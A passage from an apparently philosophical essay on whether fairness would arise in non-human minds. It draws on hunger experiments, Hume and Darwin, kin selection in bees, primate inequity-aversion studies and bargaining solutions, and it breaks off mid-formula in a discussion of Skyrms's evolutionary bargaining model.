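Scarcity may make fairness useful, but perhaps people care about unfair shares because they know how hunger feels. If so, a being that never felt hunger might follow a rule for dividing chips but not mind when somebody broke it. Researchers can test a small part of this idea by making people hungry.

Aarøe and Petersen (2013), in *Hunger Games*, asked 104 university students to go without food and drink for four hours, then randomly gave half of them Sprite and half sugar-free Sprite Zero. They then measured the students' blood glucose and asked how far they agreed with six statements about social welfare. Students who drank the sugar-free version supported welfare slightly more, averaging 0.58 against 0.53. The standardised effect of the sugary drink was −0.16, with a p-value of 0.05, which is right at the usual cutoff even though the test was one-sided in the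 predicted direction.

The students also divided 2,000 Danish kroner (about $350) between themselves and a stranger, knowing that two participants picked at random would really get the money. The drink made no detectable difference to how much they gave away. The average was 36% after the sugary drink and 37% after the sugar-free one, according to Pacific Standard's *Low Glucose Liberals*. Aarøe and Petersen call the extra support for welfare "cheap talk", meant to get other people to share. This is a reasonable guess, but the students answered in private, so they had nobody to persuade.

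Petersen, Aarøe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Welfare and the Psychology of Food Sharing*, found a similar pattern in four British and Danish studies. Hungry people supported welfare more but acted more greedily. In one study, according to Pacific Standard's *Before-Lunch Liberals*, students tried to take more money from another player before lunch than after it. However, the two research teams overlap, and no independent team seems to have replicated the result on welfare attitudes.

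*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies, mainly of sharing and cooperation, with 795 participants in total. In two laboratory experiments, participants ate nothing after 10 p.m., and the next day a randomly chosen half got food before the tasks (two chocolate puddings each, in one experiment). In the third study, students at a lecture reported how hungry they were. For the fourth, the researchers recruited people entering or leaving a cafeteria at lunchtime.

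The people at the cafeteria divided either six euros or ten packs of nuts with a stranger. Those who hadn't eaten gave away €2.60 on average, and those who had gave €2.67. With nuts, the averages were 5.19 and 5.39 packs. To combine all the tasks, the researchers used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

| Kind of task | Effect of hunger ($d$) | 95% confidence interval |
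|---|---|---|
| Only the participant's own choice matters | 0.108 less generous | 0.001 to 0.216 |
| Other players' choices matter too | 0.076 more generous | 0.296 more to 0.143 less |

By convention, even a $d$ of 0.2 is small. The researchers also told 197 other people what the cafeteria group had given after lunch and asked them to guess what the hungry group had given. The average guess was €1.96, so people apparently expect hunger to reduce generosity much more than it does.

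Hunger had a clearer effect when students had a plate of cookies in front of them. In *Sharing in need*, Van Dillen, Lelieveld and colleagues (2021) gave each student five Oreos to divide with another student, an odd number so that nobody could split them evenly. In the larger of two experiments, with 220 students, those who had fasted overnight gave away 2.94 cookies on average, still more than half, while the others gave away 3.68 ($d = 0.77$). Students also gave more to someone who had fasted (3.60 cookies) than to someone who had not (3.01; $d = 0.60$). The effect of the giver's own hunger was much the same in the other experiment, with 45 students.

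Four students broke a cookie in two so that both people could have exactly two and a half. This was against the instructions, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. In all four cases, both students had fasted. Four people are not much evidence, but hunger doesn't seem to have made them indifferent to equality.

The cookie results fit the need rule, because hunger raised the need of whoever felt it. They don't suggest that hungry students changed their minds about which rule was fair. *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) also concludes that blood glucose affects decisions about getting food differently from other decisions. The results with the nuts outside the cafeteria fit this less well, though an overnight fast is a stronger treatment than a late lunch.

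Whether people reject unfair offers reflects their judgment of fairness more directly than how much they share. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found that very hungry people and very full people both rejected more unfair offers than mildly hungry people. If hunger simply made people care about fairness, the very full people should have rejected the fewest.

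Outside the laboratory, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) analysed about half a million criminal cases in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was more intense. The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* puts the rise during Ramadan at about 40%, with judges 10% more likely to acquit for each extra hour of fasting. Other judges showed no such rise. But Ramadan is a religious ritual as well as a fast, and one of the researchers suggested that its idea of clemency might help explain the change.

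Everyone in these studies, fed or fasting, had been hungry before and belongs to a species that gets hungry, so the studies can't show whether a species that never hungered would have developed fairness intuitions. They can show whether a person's present hunger affects their choices, and it seems to do so a little, mostly when food is at stake. They do count against the idea that people must feel hungry to care how a good is divided. Häusser and colleagues also point out that they studied ordinary daily hunger, not the chronic kind that threatens people's lives.

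### Desperate want and the fear of death

Hume's example of famine suggests that fairness can still apply when property rights don't. He asks whether anyone would call it a crime if hungry people seized bread and divided it equally. The owner no longer has a right to the bread, but the people who took it still follow a rule of equal shares. Hubin (1989), in *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice*, argues that severe scarcity needs separate principles for cases where even the best use of the available goods can't give everyone an acceptable minimum. One such principle is to draw lots for the only dose of an antidote.

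People in a starving city break the rules because they are afraid of dying. Animals that starve just as humans do but face it calmly might respect each other's property to the end, and some would die outside a neighbour's full pantry. In Hume's terms, their rules would have become useless or harmful, but they would lack the fear that makes humans abandon such rules in time.

Suppose instead that shortages can't kill. The animals dry out when food fails and revive unharmed with the next rain, or a program's owner can pause it and later restart it from a saved copy. Then $m_i = 0$, so the supply can't fall below what everyone needs to survive. Scarcity remains moderate however little there is, and Hume's excuse for grabbing never applies, so these beings might have more use for rules of justice than humans do. They could also take turns more easily, since waiting matters less if you have unlimited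 time. But the need rule would lose most of its urgency, because going without would only mean a delay.

### No power to resist

The inequalities do not include strength, which Hume treats as a separate condition. He imagines rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He writes that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would not be under any restraint of justice towards them. They also could not own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. As with abundance, the reasoning is that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and breaking them against these creatures would never cause us any inconvenience.

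Suppose a creature too weak to resist me grows a crop and I take it. If the creature had owned a gun, I might not have got away with it, but it is hard to see how the gun could affect whether I had a right to the crop. Being weak makes someone easier to rob, but that seems a poor reason to say that robbing them is not unjust. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor, 2014) rejects the standard accounts in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because of whom they exclude from justice.

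Hume's own examples make the problem worse. He thinks animals are clearly in the position of the weak creatures. He says Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that the Indians were in that position too, and they abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, but that women's charm and skill usually win them a share of the rights of society. Hume calls the men's rule a "severe tyranny", so he is hardly defending it. Still, on his account women seem to get their rights through their influence over men, and a woman without any influence would have as good a claim to those rights.

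A Humean can reply that the objection confuses humanity with justice. Our feeling about robbing the helpless is humanity, which Hume's theory leaves in place. Justice is a set of rules that people keep because others keep them too, and nobody can keep such rules with a creature whose cooperation makes no difference. This is partly a dispute over a word, since a humane person might leave the creatures their crops anyway. But the distinction matters to the creatures because, on the Humean view, if we stop being gentle they can complain that we are cruel, but not that we have taken what is theirs.

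The Humean can also say that no group of humans is really so weak. People who can't resist alone find allies, and strong people weaken with age. This is a good reason to include all humans in the rules, but it wouldn't give aliens or machines with a permanent advantage a reason to include us.

In the experiments behind *Less power or powerless?* (2008), people dividing a good offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more when the other person had no power at all. The researchers attributed the increase to a feeling of social responsibility. The powerless recipients did not expect larger offers, and would rather have had some power.

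Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, found no such increase. They put 256 students in groups of four, and in each group one student, the proposer, divided 100 points. Proposers gave away about 66 points when the others could easily cancel the proposer's share, 52 when this was hard, and 51 when it was impossible. Afterwards the researchers asked how much it would have been fair for the proposer to keep. Proposers said 30 on average when their share had been easy to cancel and 45 when it had been impossible. The other students said 30 and 32 in the same two conditions. These differences were not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If they are real, power changes the fairness judgments of the people who have it more than those of the people who don't.

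The 2008 result fits Hume's view that compassion can restrain the strong where justice does not. But he relied on human compassion and put humans in the strong position. If visitors or machines were as far above us as we are above his weak creatures, they would gain nothing by respecting our property, and only their kindness, if they had any, would protect us.

Hume thinks justice would also be missing among beings that never need each other. He imagines a species in which each individual can survive and reproduce alone and has no dealings with the rest. Such a being, he writes, would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would always put itself first. If two of them wanted the same patch of sun, they would fight over it. If they needed each other to breed, families would form at once, with rules for living together that at first covered only their members.

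## Kinship and social life: what hive insects and monkeys suggest

Hume's solitary creatures would have no use for justice because they never need each other. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin imagined the opposite extreme, people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. He had hardly any doubt that unmarried women would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

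When food runs short in autumn, worker honeybees drive out the males, or drones, who are their brothers. Queens attack young queens. Darwin claimed that creatures with human intelligence and this way of life would have a conscience that approved of it.

His account of where a conscience comes from applies to any social animal:

1. Social instincts make the animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help other members of its group.
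2. Once it can remember its past actions clearly, it regrets the times when a brief urge overcame these lasting instincts. Hunger, for example, is strong before a meal and hard to recall after one.
3. Once it has language, the group can express how it wants each member to act.
4. Habit strengthens all of this.

None of these steps determines what the animal will feel obliged to do. Darwin compares conscience to the sense of beauty, which he thinks various animals have, although they admire very different things. The bee passage is about duty in general and does not mention fair shares. Still, bees divide breeding and shelter very unequally, since one female does nearly all the breeding and the workers throw out the males before winter.

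### Cobbe, Sidgwick and the superior bee

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and social reformer, thought Darwin's theory would destroy morality if people came to believe it. Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* quotes her complaint that it turns our moral sense into a "provincial prejudice", at which better-informed people on Mars would smile in derision. She assumes there are moral facts for the Martians to know, since she describes them as better informed and not just different. Darwin's comparison of morality with beauty suggests that Martians would just have a different conscience, suited to life on Mars.

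Darwin answered in a footnote to his second edition. He thought Cobbe had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He also hoped that few people's belief in virtue depended on rejecting his theory.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution to the population problem. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

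That reply answers Sidgwick, but Lillehammer points out that it creates a problem for Darwin's answer to Cobbe. If serving the community is enough to justify what the bees do, it would also justify infanticide wherever it served the community, which Darwin presumably didn't want to say. He never explains how to tell whether a change in circumstances justifies a change in morals or merely causes it.

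Lillehammer also uses Sidgwick's later book, *The Methods of Ethics*, to build a better defence of him. Sidgwick thought that some moral principles are self-evident, like the axioms of geometry. One of them is that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. On this view, bee-people who had never grasped this principle would be missing something, as they would if they had never grasped arithmetic.

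Lillehammer doubts that such general principles settle much about the bees, and the drones are a good example. Suppose every drone that stays for the winter eats honey that would have kept one worker alive. Counting everyone's good equally wouldn't require the hive to keep the drones. It might support choosing who leaves by lot, or raising fewer drones in the first place, which would be a milder solution of the kind Sidgwick had in mind.

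### Why relatives matter

"The good of the community" is also too simple as biology, because bees in the same hive don't all gain from the same things. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton published a rule for when natural selection favours helping another animal at a cost to oneself:

$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, and $B$ is the number the other animal gains. The *relatedness*, $r$, is the probability that a gene in one animal is also present in the other through common descent. Human full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a gene that leads someone to have one fewer child in order to help a sibling spreads if the sibling has more than two extra children as a result. For first cousins, with a relatedness of 1/8, the gain must be more than eight. The rule describes which genes spread, so it can hold without any animal calculating these numbers.

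Bees inherit their genes in an unusual way. A drone hatches from an unfertilised egg, so he has no father and carries one set of genes instead of two. All his daughters therefore get exactly the same genes from him, and these make up half of what they have. The other half comes from the queen, and any two daughters have an even chance of getting the same version of each of her genes. The relatedness of full sisters is therefore

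$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which hatch into males. The same reasoning gives a worker's relatedness to everyone she might help to raise:

| Relative of a worker | Calculation | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Full sister | ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ | 3/4 |
| Own son | ½ | 1/2 |
| Full sister's son | ¾ × ½ | 3/8 |
| Brother (the queen's son) | ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ | 1/4 |
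| Half-sister (another father) | ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ | 1/4 |
| Half-sister's son | ¼ × ½ | 1/8 |

A worker bee is related to a full sister by 3/4 and to a brother by 1/4. If workers raised equal numbers of each, the average would be 1/2, the same as for their own young, so the 3/4 alone would not explain why they raise the queen's young instead.

The lower rows explain something stranger. If the queen has mated with only one drone, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons (3/8) than to the queen's (1/4), so she has no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. Now suppose the queen has mated with $n$ drones, each of whom has fathered an equal share of the workers. Most workers are then half-sisters, and a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

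$$\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{3}{8}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\times\frac{1}{8}=\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{4n}$$

If a queen mates with two drones, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4, the same as her relatedness to the queen's sons. With ten drones, her relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15, so workers gain by destroying each other's eggs and leaving the queen's alone. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more drones, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

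A worker is still more closely related to her own sons than to any other male, so the same bee can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs. Bees can do this without judging anyone's conduct, even though the result resembles a law with offenders and police. In an 1874 letter published online by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin wrote that the lower social animals may be said to have an obligation not to habitually kill each other, because otherwise they couldn't live in groups. He added that no one would call this a moral obligation, and he reserved "moral" for creatures that can approve or disapprove of their own conduct.

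### Would close relatives need fairness?

Hamilton's rule also suggests how much two relatives would have to quarrel about. Suppose two animals find a windfall of 12 slices, and each extra slice adds less to an animal's success in breeding the more it has already eaten. To make this exact, let success grow with the logarithm of the number of slices. An animal that takes $x$ slices then does best, counting its relative's success at the rate $r$, when it maximises

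$$\ln x + r\ln(12-x), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x=\frac{12}{1+r}$$

| Relatedness | Slices each would like | Slices they both claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |

Closer kinship shrinks the dispute, but it disappears only when the two are genetically identical. Even then they agree on equal shares only because the example makes their bodies alike. If one could raise more young from the same food, both would want that one to have the larger share. Such animals would need a way to work out where food does the most good, but they would not need a rule to protect either of them from the other. (Copies of a computer program share no genes, so this arithmetic applies to them only if they also share a goal.)

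In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares discuss an old science fiction idea, aliens related to each other the way ants are. Ant workers are much more closely related to their queen than people in an organisation the size of an ant colony are to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such aliens wouldn't need the general sense of alliance and reciprocity that helped our ancestors. They also imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Evolution might have given those aliens exact kinship instincts, so that they cared 50 percent about one individual and 12.5 percent about another, and never developed a friendliness that could extend to anyone.

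They argue more broadly that human kindness depends on accidents of primate history. They would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders.

The ant argument is plausible for a colony of near-clones, but real hives don't fit it so well. The average relatedness between two workers is

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

which is 0.30 when the queen has mated with ten drones. Two honeybee workers are thus, on average, less closely related than two human siblings, and human siblings are not famous for never arguing over shares. The workers cooperate anyway, partly because they eat each other's eggs. Biologists think that queens mated only once when colony life began, so close kinship may have mattered more in starting hives than it does in running them.

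The argument also covers only dealings inside the colony. Two ant-like cities descended from different queens would be nearly unrelated, which in the table above puts all 12 slices in dispute. If the cities could hurt each other or trade, they would have the same reasons to settle on rules as individual people do. Their citizens might have strong views about fair borders between cities but none about how to share food fairly within their own.

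### Cucumbers and grapes

Monkeys and apes are a better test of whether social life alone leads to fairness, because many cooperate with unrelated animals. Brosnan proposed in *A hypothesis of the co-evolution of cooperation and responses to inequity* that reactions to unequal treatment evolved together with cooperation. This fits partner choice, since an animal that notices it is getting less than its partner can look for a new one.

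Researchers call the dislike of unequal shares *inequity aversion*. It is *disadvantageous* when the animal objects to getting less than another and *advantageous* when it objects to getting more. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the first experiment on it in animals, using five female capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sat side by side, and each could return a token to the experimenter for food. When both got cucumber, they kept trading. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other monkey often refused to hand over the token or wouldn't eat the cucumber, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter.

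*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes two further conditions from that experiment. In one, the neighbour got the grape without doing anything for it, and the monkeys refused more often than when both got cucumber. In the other, the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage next door, and the monkeys again refused more often, although no other monkey was getting anything. Seeing a grape but getting cucumber may therefore annoy a monkey enough to make it refuse.

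Refusing food is also an odd way for a monkey to protest unequal treatment. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, compares these tasks with the ultimatum game, which researchers often use with people. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A person who refuses a low offer makes the result more equal, but a capuchin that refuses cucumber makes it less equal, because its neighbour still has the grape.

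Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave 11 chimpanzees a version of the ultimatum game in 2007. In each pair, the first chimpanzee chose between two trays, each holding ten raisins already divided between the two animals. It could pull its chosen tray only halfway. The second chimpanzee then either pulled the tray the rest of the way, so both could eat, or left it out of reach. One tray always offered eight raisins to the first animal and two to the second, while the split on the other tray varied.

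The chimpanzees that went first mostly chose the tray that gave them eight and their partner two, even when they could have offered five each. Their partners accepted nearly every offer that gave them anything, and often accepted even when they got nothing. People quite often turn down an offer of a fifth, so the chimpanzees behaved more like the selfish players in an economics textbook than people do.

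Darby Proctor and colleagues, including Brosnan and de Waal, got a different result in 2013 with six chimpanzees. One chimpanzee in each pair chose between two tokens. One token split six rewards equally, and the other gave the chooser five and the partner one. When the partner played no part, the chooser tended to pick the selfish token. When the partner had to pass the token on to the experimenter, the chooser picked the equal one more often. Twenty young children chose in much the same way.

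But none of the partners ever refused an offer, whichever token they got. The choosers may have understood that they needed someone's help, but they never lost food by being stingy. Jensen and colleagues replied that the chimpanzees who received offers had again taken whatever they could get. Both studies used few animals, and they had different ways of making an offer, so I would not expect their results to agree exactly. But neither study found a chimpanzee that gave up food because its share was too small.

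### Disappointed expectation

The main alternative explanation to inequity aversion is *disappointment*. An animal that sees a grape expects a grape, or at least finds cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. In a second version of this explanation, the animal reacts to an experimenter who could give it something better and doesn't, without comparing itself with its neighbour.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues designed a 2017 experiment with nine chimpanzees to separate these explanations. The chimpanzee being tested always got the worse food. Either a person or a machine handed out the food, and the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. If the chimpanzees minded unequal shares, they should have refused most often when there was a partner, but if they only expected better food, they should have refused equally often in all four conditions. They refused more often when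 a person handed out the food, whether or not there was a partner, so they seem to have minded how the person treated them.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward. The data covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The researchers estimated how much each situation changed the odds of a refusal, and allowed the effect to differ between species, studies and individual animals. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the results for all species are:

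| Comparison | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The second row means that an animal that normally refuses 10% of rewards would refuse about 16%. The third row is the most direct test of inequity aversion, because the animal sees the better food in both conditions. It shows no sign that the animal responds to whether a partner gets that food. Studies using equivalent procedures with people did find that comparison with others had an effect beyond disappointment.

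The result is less conclusive for single species. The last comparison included only 30 capuchins, from three studies. Their odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.39, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29, which is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. Ritov and colleagues also got data for only 23 of the 30 studies that qualified, though just one of the missing seven had reported inequity aversion. They left out all the dog studies, many of which reported inequity aversion, because those studies usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops.

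Ritov and colleagues suggest that cooperative animals may lack a sense of fairness, despite its usefulness, because they settle who gets what by rank and so have little need for it. Recognising unfair treatment in an experiment is also demanding, because the animal has to keep track of its own reward and its partner's, compare them, and realise that the experimenter could have treated the two animals alike.

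### Experiments since 2024

The best evidence against this conclusion comes from bonobos that Radovanović and colleagues tested at Leipzig Zoo. Six bonobos exchanged tokens for food while both kinds of food stayed in view, so the sight of a grape could disappoint them whatever their partner received. Adding data from an earlier study brought the total to nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would trade were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better.

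The second experiment, which repeated the machine test with the same six animals, is harder to interpret. The three bonobos that got their food from a machine refused most when a partner was getting the better food, as inequity aversion predicts. The three that got theirs from a person showed no such increase, although a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation and call for more research. A statement in the Max Planck Society's *Bonobos react negatively to inequity* more confidently describes the reaction as a genuine aversion to unequal treatment, which is a strong conclusion to draw from six bonobos.

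Brosnan's team instead made the unequal treatment occasional, giving an animal's partner better food in either a quarter or half of the trials. The study tested chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys, according to a Russian news report, *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости* (Петрова, 2026). The researchers reasoned that it may not be worth abandoning a partner over an occasional bad deal.

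None of the four species refused more because of the inequality, although the same chimpanzees and capuchins had reacted to it in earlier studies. The animals refused more often when alone than with a partner. The researchers think that the animals may tolerate occasional inequality, or that refusal may be a poor way to measure what they notice, since animals rarely turn down food. The second explanation would also weaken the earlier studies that used refusals as evidence for inequity aversion.

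Capuchins keep track of some things their partners do. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 study of tufted capuchins, notes that the monkeys have repeatedly returned favours in food-sharing experiments. Results on inequity, by contrast, vary with apparently minor details of the test. A partner's hunger also seems to have only a small or unreliable effect on sharing, so capuchins may have something like reciprocity without the equality rule or the need rule.

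Chimpanzees may also expect more from some companions than from others. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that human fairness grew out of expectations like these, which at first applied only within particular relationships. In an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to take away a tray of pineapple that another chimpanzee was eating from. According to *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers*, a 2026 article on Primatology.net, every chimpanzee pulled the rope when no other chimpanzee was there to lose the fruit. They showed some restraint towards friends, stealing from them less often than from strangers, but they still took a friend's fruit more than half the time.

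### Objecting to getting more

Even if capuchins do mind getting less than their neighbours, they might be envious rather than fair, since the monkey with the grape doesn't hand it back. Brosnan (2008), in *How primates (including us!) respond to inequity*, reports that neither of the two primate species she discusses changed its behaviour when it benefited from the inequity. Christen and Glock (2012), in *The (Limited) Space for Justice in Social Animals*, argue that inequity aversion in animals is almost entirely about the animal's own share, and so is not a real sense of justice.

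Human children also object to getting less than others several years before they object to getting more. At around three or four, they give up sweets or other rewards to avoid getting less, but they don't reliably do so to avoid getting more until about seven or eight.

Alex Shaw and Shoham Choshen-Hillel (2017) tested whether ordinary people would call the first reaction fairness. They invented an alien species, the Knobies, so that people would rely less on what they knew about humans or animals. Knobies do jobs much like ours and claim that fairness is important to them. In the first experiment, which had 103 American participants, some read that Knobies get upset when they are paid less than others for the same work, but not when they are paid more. The rest read the reverse. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Knobies really care about fairness. The Knobies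 who minded only getting less scored 3.48, below the midpoint of 4, while those who minded only getting more scored 5.32.

One possible explanation is that objecting to a larger share costs money, unlike objecting to a smaller one. In the second experiment, with 101 people, both kinds of Knobies therefore gave up two dollars. Both chose nothing for everybody over two dollars for themselves, but one kind did so when someone else would have received eight dollars, and the other when someone else would have received one. The ratings hardly changed, at 3.30 and 5.08.

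The third experiment, with 208 people, also tested what happens when readers get only half of the information:

| What people read about the Knobies | Average rating for caring about fairness |
|---|---|
| They mind getting less (nothing about getting more) | 6.33 |
| They mind getting more (nothing about getting less) | 6.30 |
| They mind getting more, but not getting less | 5.29 |
| They mind getting less, but not getting more | 3.27 |

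People who read only that the Knobies minded getting less seem to have assumed that the Knobies also minded inequality in general. Readers of news stories about capuchins and grapes have similarly limited information, which may help explain why so many people think the monkeys have a sense of fairness. In a fourth experiment, 203 participants rated how envious the Knobies were. They gave 4.96 out of 7 to Knobies who objected only to getting less and 2.06 to those who objected only to getting more.

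These are Americans' views about how to use an English word, and they can't show what fairness is. They do suggest a useful test for an unfamiliar species, which is to give one member too much and see what it does. But Darwin's bee-people might confuse the test. A worker who gave up her own food without complaint but was outraged that anyone had let a drone stay for the winter would be objecting on behalf of the hive, not any individual bee.

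## Bargaining: could very different minds arrive at the same rules?

Imagine two hives of Darwin's bee-people, descended from different queens, with a single meadow between them. Each hive wants all of it, but a war would kill workers on both sides and trample the flowers, so both would do better with almost any agreed border. If we replace one hive with a colony of machines that wants the meadow for solar panels, the problem stays much the same. This suggests a reason why very different minds might end up with similar ideas of fairness:

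1. Agents who want the same thing, and can hurt each other over it, usually lose something by fighting.
2. Many divisions would leave all of them better off than a fight, so they need a way to pick one.
3. If one side proposes "more for us", the other can propose the same with the names swapped, and neither has a reason to give way.
4. A division that treats both sides alike avoids this, and neither side needs to know anything about the other's body or history to think of it.
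5. So agents with little else in common would tend to settle on rules that treat the parties alike.

None of these steps depends on food, kinship or sympathy. But step 3 assumes that neither side is much stronger than the other, and there may be more than one way to treat the parties alike.

### Two bargaining solutions

A *bargaining solution* is a mathematical rule that picks one division from all those the parties could agree on. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. The rule he was looking for had to meet four conditions:

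- No other possible deal would be better for both parties.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- The units used to measure each party's benefit make no difference, so we can double all the numbers for one party without changing the deal.

Only one rule meets all four. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' benefits from a deal, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get without one, the rule picks the deal with the largest value of

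$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of the two parties' gains, measured in units that make each party's gain 1. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because drawing lots between such a deal and the first one, with the right odds, would give a larger product. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set that adds imaginary deals with totals of 2 or less. In that set, the first two conditions pick a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the outcome, so 1 each is also the answer to the original problem.

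Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, got a different rule by replacing one of Nash's four conditions. They dropped the condition about ruling deals out and required instead that a party should not lose when its possibilities improve. Nash's rule can break this requirement. Suppose two parties can choose a deal worth 1 to the first and nothing to the second, the reverse of that deal, or a compromise worth 0.75 to each, and they can also draw lots between deals. Nash's rule picks the compromise. If a fourth deal becomes available, worth 1 to the first party and 0.7 to the second, Nash's rule switches to it because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. The second party then gets less, even though it has more options.

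The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this example both get about 0.77, by drawing lots between the new deal and the one that gives the second party everything.

### H and M divide one unit

Suppose H and M divide one unit of a resource, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. H gets a share $x$ and a benefit of $\sqrt{x}$, so each addition to its share helps it less than the one before, as with an animal eating until it is full. M gets the rest and a benefit of $1-x$, so each equal addition helps it by the same amount, as with a machine that can always make equally good use of one more chip.

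Nash's rule maximises $\sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1-x=2x$, so H gets a third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal benefits here, because the most either party could hope for is a benefit of 1. Solving $\sqrt{x}=1-x$ gives H about 0.38.

| Rule | H's share | H's benefit | M's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
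| Nash | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

All three rules are symmetric, since none of them would change if H and M swapped names along with their tastes. They give different results because each equalises something different. An equal split equalises what the parties receive, and Kalai–Smorodinsky equalises how close each comes to its best possible result. Nash's rule chooses the split at which moving a little more to either party would raise its benefit by the same percentage as it lowered the other's. At an equal split, moving a hundredth of the unit from H to M lowers H's benefit by 1% and raises M's by 2%, so Nash's rule gives M more than half.

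If H and M had the same tastes, all three rules would give half to each. So symmetry leads similar creatures to agree, and humans also find it easiest to agree in such cases.

H gets less under Nash's rule than under an equal split because it is easier to satisfy. H would be as happy with a quarter of the unit for certain as with a coin flip for all of it, while M would need half for certain. H therefore has more reason to fear that the talks will break down. People who believe in the need rule would probably find this backwards, since a small first share matters more to H than to M.

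People don't follow any of these formulas consistently. In bargaining experiments, some reach results close to Nash's, but others look for a simple agreement that both sides can accept.

### Equal division without reasoning

Nash's bargainers are far better informed than any real animal. In the 1990s the American philosopher Brian Skyrms studied players that don't reason at all. Two players each demand a share of a cake. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

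Even perfect reasoning wouldn't settle this game, because demanding 30% is the best reply to a demand for 70%, just as demanding half is the best reply to a demand for half. Game theorists call such a pair of demands a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), which Skyrms co-wrote, notes that people asked for a just division rely heavily on two of Nash's conditions: that nothing goes to waste, and that people in equal positions get equal shares.

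In Skyrms's model, each player has a fixed demand, and demands that earn more than average become more common through offspring or imitation. Suppose the possible demands are a third, a half and two thirds. If everyone demands half, a newcomer who demands two thirds gets nothing and one who demands a third gets only a third, so the equality rule is stable.

A population where half the players demand two thirds of the cake and the other half demand one third is also stable. Greedy players get two thirds half the time and nothing otherwise, so they average a third, which is what modest players always get. A newcomer who demands half gets it only from modest players, so it averages a quarter and dies out. Everyone does worse than under equal division because greedy players waste the cake whenever they meet each other. From random starting points, about six populations in ten ended up dividing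 equally, and the rest got stuck in an unequal mixture.

Skyrms's remedy was to let players meet their own type more often than chance would predict. Say a player meets its own type for certain with probability $e$, and otherwise meets someone at random. In the unequal mixture, a newcomer who demands half now averages

$$\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{e}{2}$$

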